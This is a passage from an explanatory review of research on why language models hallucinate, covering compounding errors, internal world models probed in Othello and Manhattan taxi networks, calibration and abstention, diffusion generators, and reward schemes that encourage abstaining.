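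The results differ from those of Zhao and colleagues partly because GPT-4o was much more accurate than most of the models Chakrabarti tested. The difference may also depend on whether later text relies on the error. If a model wrongly answers that a number isn't prime, its explanation has to support that answer, whereas an account of an actor's career doesn't depend on his birth date. Planting a false birth date was therefore a mild test. A biography that began by calling Harrison Ford a surgeon might go wrong for much longer.

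A model doesn't need to recall obscure facts to summarize a document, because the source is in its context. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that most models they tested were still least faithful to the source near the end of a long summary. They scored each fifth of the summary by how well the source supported it. For documents of about 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B didn't show this decline, and for documents of about 3,000 tokens its score rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Both models generate one token at a time, so generating text this way doesn't always cause a decline.

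Yang and colleagues noticed that Llama gave its own earlier sentences far more weight as it neared the end, while Mistral didn't. Summarising the document in chunks and then merging the results nearly eliminated Llama's drop at the end. These results support LeCun's worry that a model can go wrong by relying on its own text, but suggest that developers can address the problem without replacing the generator.

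### Decisive tokens and self-correction

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the assumption that every token carries the same risk. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they give these key tokens an error rate of their own:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, a is their error rate, and b is the much lower error rate for the other tokens. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens, a is 1%, and b is practically zero. The chance of a correct answer is then about 40%. If the answer grows to 10,000 tokens, the chance falls to about 0.01% if k grows to 900, but stays at about 40% if k remains 90.

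The result therefore depends on how fast k grows. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that it grows more slowly than the text and may level off, but they drew this from other people's results and didn't fit the formula to data. Their argument is plausible for an essay that develops a few premises, but much less so for a biography, where nearly every sentence adds a fact. The tokens that depend on distant context also aren't necessarily the ones that settle facts. For example, a birth year may depend only on the name just before it.

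Models can also correct errors explicitly in their output. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave a small Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model objected that this wasn't true and named Facebook instead, but on other attempts it accepted the false premise. These few trials show that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens. Sawtell-Rickson adds that LeCun's preferred alternative, a world model that predicts one state after another, will also drift if its predictions are imperfect.

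Reasoning models have more opportunity to recover from errors because they can discard a wrong step before the user sees an answer. Whether they do so depends partly on training. Edited text seldom contains a mistake followed by its correction, so models see few examples of recovery in pretraining, but reinforcement learning rewards them for reaching the right answer even after a bad start.

### A proof from a session of 16 million tokens

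The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and for decades computer scientists found only slight improvements. Many came to believe the 3SUM hypothesis, which says that no method can reduce the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. An internal Anthropic model discovered the underlying algorithm while working on a related cryptography problem, in one session that produced 16 million tokens without human input.

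If the chance of an error per token were one in 100,000, LeCun's formula would give less than one chance in 10⁶⁹ that all 16 million tokens were correct. For an even chance, the error rate would have to be about one in 23 million. The session much more likely contained many mistakes and dead ends that the model abandoned or repaired, which was possible because only the final argument had to be right.

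It is less clear what made this possible. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report the length of the session but not how it was organised. The model may have pursued several ideas in parallel, run programs to test them, or had help from a separate system that ranked its attempts. Anthropic confirmed the main results in Lean after the two researchers had simplified and strengthened the proof and finished their paper. This is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't explain how the model found it. We also can't tell from one success how many similar sessions failed. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports another major result from an internal Claude model, also formalised in Lean. The result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to determine whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied. This second success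 makes luck a less likely explanation, though we still can't calculate a success rate from two successes.

LeCun could reasonably discount both results, because he now exempts mathematics and systems in which a separate network chooses among candidate outputs. The published account of the 3SUM session doesn't mention such a network, but doesn't rule one out. Either way, the result is evidence against his 2024 view that autoregressive models are bad at mathematics, but much weaker evidence against his present position.

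Errors are also easier to recover from in mathematics than in most subjects. A false step often leads to a contradiction or fails when the model tries it on a small example, so the model can find the mistake as it keeps working. A wrong birthday usually contradicts nothing else in the answer. In the two-state model, the chance of recovery may therefore be high for a proof and close to zero for an isolated fact.

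### Why short answers can be false

We can use Chakrabarti's measurements to estimate how much error is present at the start of an answer, before length can affect it. The table gives Qwen3-32B's rates of unsupported claims on three sets of subjects. The last column is the rate at the start divided by the average for the whole answer.

| Subjects | Start of answer | Whole answer | Start as share of whole |
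|---|---|---|---|
| General topics | 11% | 25% | 45% |
| Biographies | 14% | 35% | 40% |
| Subjects from real chatbot conversations | 45% | 63% | 72% |

On general topics and biographies, more than half of the unsupported claims would disappear if the model stayed as accurate as it was at the start. Length therefore matters a good deal for a model of this kind, either because early errors lead to later ones or because the model runs out of familiar facts. On subjects from real conversations, nearly three quarters of the unsupported claims would remain even if accuracy never fell.

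The birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai are an extreme case, because an answer that is only a date has no earlier mistakes that could cause the error and no familiar facts for the model to state first.

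## Experiments on what models represent about the world and their own uncertainty

The length of an answer can't explain why a model gets a birthday wrong, so the cause must be what the model learned, or failed to learn, in training. Researchers can test LeCun's claim that language models lack a world model, and Bengio's claim that they lack calibrated belief, by examining the numbers inside a network and comparing its confidence with its accuracy.

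### A game board inside a next-token predictor

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) used the board game Othello as a very small world. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flipping each other's discs. The paper trained a network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network's moves are legal more than 99% of the time.

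A network might manage this by memorising which moves tend to follow which, so the researchers used probes to test whether Othello-GPT tracked the board. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. The probes successfully predicted whether each square was black, white or empty.

A sufficiently powerful probe might work out the board from the moves by itself, so the researchers also altered the activations to encode a different board. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed accordingly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the encoded board helps cause the output.

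Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, did poorly at first. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Dubois notes that linear probes recover the board with over 99% accuracy once the labels are changed to match. This is better evidence than the original result because a linear probe can compute so little itself. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticised the reliance on probes, but its own method also supported the hypothesis when applied to larger models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

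So next-token training can produce an internal model of what the tokens describe. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules. Dubois cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that Llama-2, which was trained on ordinary text, represents geographic location and calendar time in a similarly simple form. This shows that the model has some knowledge of where and when things are, but not that it uses this knowledge whenever it writes about them.

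### A faithful map and impossible streets

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) seemed to show the opposite of the Othello result. It trained networks on sequences of turns from taxi rides through Manhattan. The best network chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map reconstructed from its routes had streets with physically impossible orientations. Routes from the true map, corrupted with errors at the same rate, produced a much better map, so the paper concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

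Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map in that network's activations. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations at least 90% of the time. They then changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the network's next turn was right for the new position. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the turn was right in more than half of the trials.

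They also inserted an intersection into the activations, gave the network a direction to turn, and looked at which intersection became more active. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. LeCun uses "world model" to mean a model that predicts the state that follows from an action, so this network has an imperfect one for the streets of Manhattan.

The impossible streets came from errors in how the network represented its current position. It has only 1,600 numbers to represent everything at each step, so its representations of the 4,516 intersections overlap. On long rides that were still far from their destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the signal for a wrong one could exceed it. The network then produced a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the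 correct intersection after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The same thing could happen with facts. A chatbot that attributes one judge's ruling to another may have learned both careers correctly and retrieved the wrong one, so a false answer doesn't by itself prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Faulty retrieval can't explain an invented birthday, though, if the training text never gave the date.

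The training data mattered more than the network's design. A network of the same size, trained on nearly shortest routes instead of random walks, reached the 90% standard at only 17% of intersections. Beckmann and colleagues also compared two smaller networks, one of which was also trained to predict its own next internal state. This extra training, which is close to what LeCun proposes with JEPA, raised the share of streets that a probe could recover from 82% to 95%. But success on rides with forced detours barely changed, from 77.5% to 78.5%.

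### Good predictions that don't transfer

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the gravitational forces on them. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have been able to do this easily. Instead, the transformer's predictions implied nonsensical laws that differed from one sample of solar systems to the next, and some of these laws didn't include distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when applied to a system that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

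Vafa and colleagues also retrained Othello networks to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, but even the wrong ones frequently allowed exactly the right set of moves. The networks had reliably learned only enough about the board to predict the next token. This is compatible with the successful probes, because information can be present in a network without affecting how it learns something new. Intersections with the same legal turns also have similar representations in the taxi network, although Beckmann and colleagues could still tell them apart.

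So LeCun is right that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good model of the world, but it is less clear that the architecture is the cause. Vafa and colleagues found weak transfer in Othello with five kinds of network, including older recurrent ones, and all five had learned by predicting the next token. Training that rewards only distinctions that affect the next token would explain the weak transfer. That explanation is closer to Bengio's diagnosis, since people can write about a true claim and a false one in much the same way.

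### Predicting the consequences of actions

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that shows up in a model's output. This makes LeCun right by definition, and every invented acronym counts as a failure of the world model. It is more useful to find out which aspects of a world the models get wrong.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on small simulated worlds in which a program always has the correct answer. In one set, an agent moves around a grid of rooms with doors, fires, floods and pressure plates, and a model answers questions about it. GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of questions about what was in view, 5.9% of those that required remembering earlier observations, and 25.3% of those about causes and the results of actions. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong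 on 20.1% of the causal questions when it answered directly and 25.2% when it reasoned first.

These results support LeCun's long-held view that language models are bad at predicting the effects of actions. But some of the harder causal levels also contain notice boards that contradict what the agent has observed, and the models tended to treat the notices as true. Bengio's distinction between a claim and a fact addresses that problem more directly than better simulation would.

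Models may not need to track the world continuously to answer questions about it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied stories in which objects move between boxes. Probes found no complete, continually updated record of the boxes. Instead, the models gathered the relevant information once a question named a box. This can work well. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports better-than-human tracking in natural stories. Gathering information this way differs from LeCun's proposed system, which maintains a state and simulates what comes next.

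Having an explicit world model doesn't prevent hallucination either. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model on 427 hours of video from games and simulated robots, paired with the action taken at each step. It could generate realistic video of what would follow a chosen action, but it sometimes replaced the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from training, or put a Pong ball back in play after a point. These failures were concentrated in situations that the training data covered thinly. The model learned by reconstructing images, which LeCun's JEPA avoids, but JEPA also has to learn from examples, so thin coverage is likely to be a problem for it too.

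### Confidence before and after post-training

Early work found that base models were better calibrated than Bengio's diagnosis might suggest. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training harms their calibration even when it improves their accuracy. The plots for GPT-4 are one example. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models could sometimes judge their own answers. They used the probability a model gave to an answer being true and the probability it gave to knowing the answer.

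The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. Forecaster A in the weather example has an error of zero. Forecaster B is off by 20 points on 100 days and by 10 points on the other 80, which gives an error of about 0.16.

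Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on a four-option multiple-choice exam, both before and after the models' post-training. They measured confidence in several ways, and the table gives the error for three of these measures, averaged across the six models.

| Measure of confidence | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
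|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an option is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Percentage the model states for each option | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Post-training raised accuracy by about five points but left the probabilities of the answer letters worse calibrated than forecaster B's. Post-training itself caused most of the miscalibration, and the chat format added a little more. Even base models stated poorly calibrated percentages. A model that claimed certainty in all four options would have an error of 0.75, and the post-trained models came close to that.

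Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Attributing the same answer to the user lowered average confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured it. The evidence was identical in both cases, so part of the stated confidence does not depend on evidence. Models may be imitating people, who tend to defend what they have already said, though the effect could also come from post-training.

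### Confidence stated in words

Newer models still overstate their confidence, but some much less than others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that the confidence OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated averaged about 98%, while its answers were right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

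The Brier score penalizes such overconfidence. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. A model that is right 82% of the time and always states 98% scores 0.82 × 0.02² + 0.18 × 0.98², or about 0.173. If it gave the same answers but always stated 82%, it would score about 0.148.

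*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to compare 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models answered reasonably well but still scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. Two models beat the single human tester. One person is a weak benchmark, but the result does show that a language model can state useful confidence levels.

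The confidence that a small model states may carry almost no information about whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of a model's probability over possible tokens is substantially better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds that a model can give the same answer several times and state a different confidence each time. A user who asks a chatbot how sure it is may therefore get a much worse estimate than its own probabilities would give.

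### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Token probabilities are hard to use with open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. Researchers can instead ask a question many times, group the answers by meaning and count how often each meaning comes up. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Among questions where 70% of a model's answers agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time.

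Nakkiran and colleagues explain how predicting tokens could produce this. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer across a set of questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of them, the model could lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers. Training would probably find such an easy improvement. But the model can only make this adjustment if it can predict which answer it will give before it writes the first word. When it reasons step by step, the answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet. Consistent with this explanation, calibration broke down when base models reasoned first. It also broke down after post-training with reinforcement learning.

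This is calibration over texts, the property behind Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate, extended from wording to meaning. Here it is also calibration about truth, because the reference answers in the quizzes are correct. The experiment refutes the idea that a model trained to imitate has no usable measure of its own uncertainty, but it doesn't test what happens when most writers are wrong, the case that matters most to Bengio.

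Semantic entropy turns the spread of meanings into one number:

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If every answer means Paris, H is zero. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai were all different, so each has a share of one third and H is ln 3, or 1.1. A high value warns that the model is probably guessing, but a misconception that the model repeats every time scores zero.

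Post-training can weaken this signal too. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce outcomes in specified proportions and measured how far their output differed from those proportions. A model that should produce heads 50% of the time but does so 84% of the time would score 0.34. Post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models scored 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 worse than their base versions, which were themselves unreliable. If post-training concentrates answers to factual questions in the same way, a chatbot could repeat one guess where its base version would give several.

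### The decision to answer or abstain

An explanation of hallucination also has to cover why a model that has some measure of its own uncertainty answers anyway. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a mechanism after studying the internals of one of its Claude models. The model declines questions about people by default, but activations that respond to familiar names switch the refusal off. The model can then invent an answer when the name is familiar but it lacks the requested fact. For example, Adam Kalai's name appears on many papers, so it might be familiar to a model whose training data didn't include his birthday.

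Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision more broadly, in ten post-trained models from five families with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. One has questions with no definite answer, and the other two include questions about supplied documents that don't contain the answer.

They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. A network gives every possible token a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Nguyen and colleagues identified tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know", and defined a margin:

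Δ = highest logit among answering tokens − highest logit among abstaining tokens

A positive margin means that the model's top answering token is more probable than its top abstaining token. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which makes the answering token about 26 times as probable. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

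The margin also partly separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The mean AUROC was 0.81, and all 30 combinations of model and benchmark were above chance. But the models still preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

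To find where the decision to answer or abstain came from, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network. They trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question while pushing them all open, then again while pushing them all closed. Components whose gates resisted the push made up a median of 5.2% of the network. Those that promoted an answer tended to act in earlier layers. Those that promoted abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

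The components that favour answering and those that favour abstaining don't have entirely separate roles. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favoured answering, the models switched from abstaining to answering more often than the reverse. Those components also help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the separation got much worse without them. Strengthening the abstention components reduced false answers but also made the models decline more questions they could have answered.

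Using the components' activity to decide whether the model should answer worked better than amplifying the components. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to make this decision, which raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points, from about 69% to 81%. It also cut wrongful abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 13%, so the improvement didn't come from extra caution. The same kind of network gave almost no improvement when it used randomly chosen components. On two benchmarks it wasn't trained on, the original network improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points.

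Because the margin exists before the model has written anything, compounding errors can't have caused the decision to answer. LeCun's argument about fixed computation fits better. If the push towards abstaining comes late in the network, more processing before the first token might let it outweigh the push towards answering. But Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which neither bigger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problems with abstention.

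The result means that a usable signal of uncertainty is partly present in the network, but the model does not use it. This agrees with Bengio's view that language models represent more of the truth than they express. It also suggests that developers could reduce some hallucinations by using the signal, without first training a new Predictor.

The study doesn't show that the models have calibrated beliefs about facts. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, and "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" is such a question, since the date exists but the model doesn't know it. Some unanswerable questions may also be recognisable from their wording, in which case the signal would reflect the type of question rather than the model's knowledge. The models were small, although the method also worked on two larger ones, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

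Semantic entropy did little better than chance on the same questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.53. One likely reason is that a model can misread a document the same way every time. Another is that ten replies of "I don't know" agree with each other as much as ten replies of "Paris". Repeated sampling detects guesses that vary from one reply to the next, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would detect an invented birthday.

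### Forecasts as a test of calibration about truth

Forecasting is a stricter test because a model can't copy an outcome that nobody has written down yet. It can imitate how pundits talk about an election, but to forecast the result well it has to turn the evidence into a calibrated probability, which is close to what Bengio wants his Predictor to do.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark,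 although its human forecasts date from 2024.

Wilson reports overall scores but no separate measure of calibration, and those scores also reward telling likely events from unlikely ones. But a team that habitually said 98% when it was right 82% of the time would probably have struggled to match professionals.

The bots' builders can also have them search the news, run a model several times and combine the results, so some of the calibration may come from these additions rather than from the language model itself. The builder's choices matter, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Still, language models that write one token at a time can supply the judgement in a system that forecasts about as well as professionals. Every question in the contest asks for a probability, so the contest doesn't test how a model responds when someone asks a chatbot for a date,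 such as a birthday.

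## Experiments that change the generator or the training reward

Good forecasts show that a system built on a language model can produce sensible probabilities, but they don't show what would stop a chatbot from inventing a birthday. Researchers can test the proposed remedies more directly by changing one part of a system and keeping the rest the same. If a different kind of generator makes fewer false statements than an autoregressive one of the same size trained on the same data, that supports LeCun's view. A drop in false statements after changing only the training reward would support Bengio's view, or the view of Kalai and colleagues that grading causes the problem.

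### Generators that fill in blanks

The leading alternative to autoregressive models is the diffusion language model. It starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills them in over many steps. At each step the network predicts all the remaining blanks at once, using the words on both sides, and keeps the predictions with the least uncertainty. It can therefore fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning.

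*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two pairs of base models, each with one diffusion model and one autoregressive model. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, is similar in architecture and size to the autoregressive LLaMA-3-8B. Dream-7B's developers built it by adapting the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to diffusion, so those two should know roughly the same facts. The models answered short questions, wrote longer answers, and responded to questions about things that don't exist.

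| | LLaMA-3-8B (autoregressive) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions answered correctly | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| False answers, as a share of short answers given | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Correct claims in long answers | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Nonexistent things treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

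Both diffusion models did worse than the models they were paired with on all four measures. But Dream gave false answers to fewer of the short questions than Qwen did (about 68% against about 73%), because it declined more of them (27% against 18%). Counting only false answers would therefore favor Dream, although it got a third fewer questions right.

Guo and Tan attribute part of the gap to these diffusion models' inability to change a word once they have filled it in. An early mistake stays, and the rest of the answer has to fit around it. LeCun's complaint about generators that never go back therefore applies to them too. Diffusion also introduced its own kind of error. In 58% of the hallucinated Dream answers that annotators examined, and 38% of LLaDA's, the text jumped to an unrelated subject such as a coding tutorial. Guo and Tan think this happens when a model fills in a stray number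 or keyword further along and then has to write text that leads up to it. *TDGNet* (2026), a paper on detecting diffusion models' errors, adds that a model's predictions can swing between true and false as it fills in the blanks, so it may have the right answer at one step and finish with a wrong one.

One result fits LeCun's argument about fixed computation. A diffusion model can spend more steps on an answer without making it longer, and Dream's long answers improved steadily as the number of steps rose from 128 to 1,024. LLaDA's answers didn't improve, and unlike Dream, it filled in its blanks mostly in the usual left-to-right order. Even with as many steps as tokens, Dream scored 0.34 on a measure combining accuracy and completeness, below Qwen's 0.39.

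A fair comparison also has to account for how much each model learns from its training. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. A diffusion model that works on the whole text at once needed about 12.8 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. Some diffusion models write in blocks, finishing one before starting the next. The most efficient of these needed 7.8 times as much computation as an autoregressive model with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times as much with blocks of four, so the gap shrank as the models came closer to writing one token at a time. LLaDA may therefore hallucinate more because it learned less, rather than because of how it writes. This objection applies less to the Dream pair, but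 adapting Qwen's weights to diffusion could have damaged some of the knowledge stored in them.

This is only modest evidence against LeCun. Diffusion models learn to reproduce text and have no separate world model, so they aren't the system he proposes. Energy-based models or models trained by joint embedding would be much closer, but Guo and Tan didn't test them. Still, LeCun wrote in 2023 that language models would have to stop being autoregressive, and in these two cases dropping autoregressive generation didn't reduce hallucination. Some newer diffusion models can edit words they have already filled in, so they would test his complaint better. Guo and Tan leave that test to future work.

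### Rewards and prompts for abstaining

Changing the reward is much easier than changing the generator. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model gives two answers to a question about someone's birthday, an invented date and "I don't know". If both score −1, neither is above average, so training favors neither. If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, it is above average, and training makes abstaining more likely.

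Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a reward of −1 for both abstentions and errors.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the reward for abstaining varied. If a correct answer earns 1, an error −1 and an abstention r, a model that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only when

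p > (1 + r)/2

With r = 0.3, the model should be at least 65% sure before answering. With r = −0.5, it needs to be only 25% sure, which is the chance of guessing correctly on a question with four options. Jha and colleagues trained two models on medical exam questions, and both stopped abstaining at r = −0.5.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt in *I-CALM*. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it that a correct answer would score 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0.4, and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Terven and colleagues left the generator unchanged and trained a separate selector, built from the same language model, to estimate whether a proposed answer was correct. Their system showed the answer only if that estimate exceeded a threshold.

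The table gives results as percentages of all questions, some calculated from the published rates. The last column shows how many correct answers would have remained if the original model had reached the same number of false answers by abstaining at random.

| Study | Model and questions | False answers, before and after | Correct answers, before and after | Correct after random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
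| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, four sets of factual questions | 63.3 → 20.5 | 36.7 → 31.0 | 11.9 |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, same questions | 70.6 → 12.9 | 28.6 → 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Jha and colleagues, r = 0.3 | Qwen3 4B, medical exam questions | 32.5 → 10.3 | 67.5 → 48.0 | 21.4 |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, questions about obscure facts | 51.7 → 20.0 | 45.3 → 36.4 | 17.5 |
| Terven and colleagues, selector | Qwen3 14B, TriviaQA | 34.1 → 4.5 | 45.3 → 26.4 | 6.0 |

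All five systems kept far more correct answers than they would have by abstaining at random, so they were selectively withholding wrong answers. The comparison by Wei and colleagues is the most informative about the cause of hallucination, because the two versions of each model differed only in the reward for abstaining. For Llama, changing that reward removed 43 false answers per 100 questions, along with six correct ones. This strongly supports the view that grading makes models guess, at least for models of this size. Wei and colleagues also found that the original Llama model abstained more and hallucinated less when they took a majority vote over more sampled answers. After training that rewarded only accuracy, the model almost never abstained, however many answers they sampled.

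GPT-5 mini improved without any training, so it must already have had some information about which answers to trust. To check how well it used that information, Zong and colleagues made it guess after each abstention. Counting those guesses, the model had originally abstained on 64% of the questions it got wrong and answered 81% of those it got right. But the elaborate prompt accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers instead ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the same number, 32.3% of the answers kept were false, compared with 35.5% under the elaborate prompt. The elaborate prompt did better than ranking on the other two models.

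The results of Jha and colleagues are less certain because their test set had only about 100 questions, but they show how abstention training can fail. With r = 0.3, the smaller of their two models, Granite 3.3 2B, abstained on every medical question and so lost every correct answer. On mathematics problems, the same model had almost never abstained before training, so there were few abstentions to reinforce and the model kept answering everything.

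A fixed reward also gives the model a single level of caution, whereas Kalai and colleagues want users to be able to choose the level. An earlier attempt to train a model on many confidence thresholds had failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces much of the failure to the usual method's practice of dividing by the group's standard deviation after subtracting its average score. In a group that contains only errors and abstentions, this division makes an error count the same whether its penalty is 1 or 9, so the threshold has no effect. The paper removes the division and also scales down the rewards at high thresholds, more strongly as training goes on, so that a few huge penalties don't dominate.

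As the accuracy requested in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained more often across eight benchmarks, going from about 19% of questions to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still about nine points below the highest level requested.

### Scores for stated confidence

Another approach is to let the model answer everything but reward it for stating an accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

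R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right.

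Some other scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, would sometimes reward the model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for one that might be correct. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, on average. An answer that was certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn zero.

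Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with training the same architecture on correctness alone, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy barely changed (63.0% and 62.1%). Prompting the ordinarily trained model to think about its uncertainty cut the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

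This is close to what Bengio's diagnosis predicts, since the model improved when developers rewarded it for estimating the probability that it was right. But the improvement only partly carried over to new subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training or the 0.40 of the base model, but still higher than that of the overconfident weather forecaster B. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

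The new reward also did not eliminate false answers. The model still got about 38% of the original kind of question wrong, and the benefit to users was a better warning.

### Caution and better judgement

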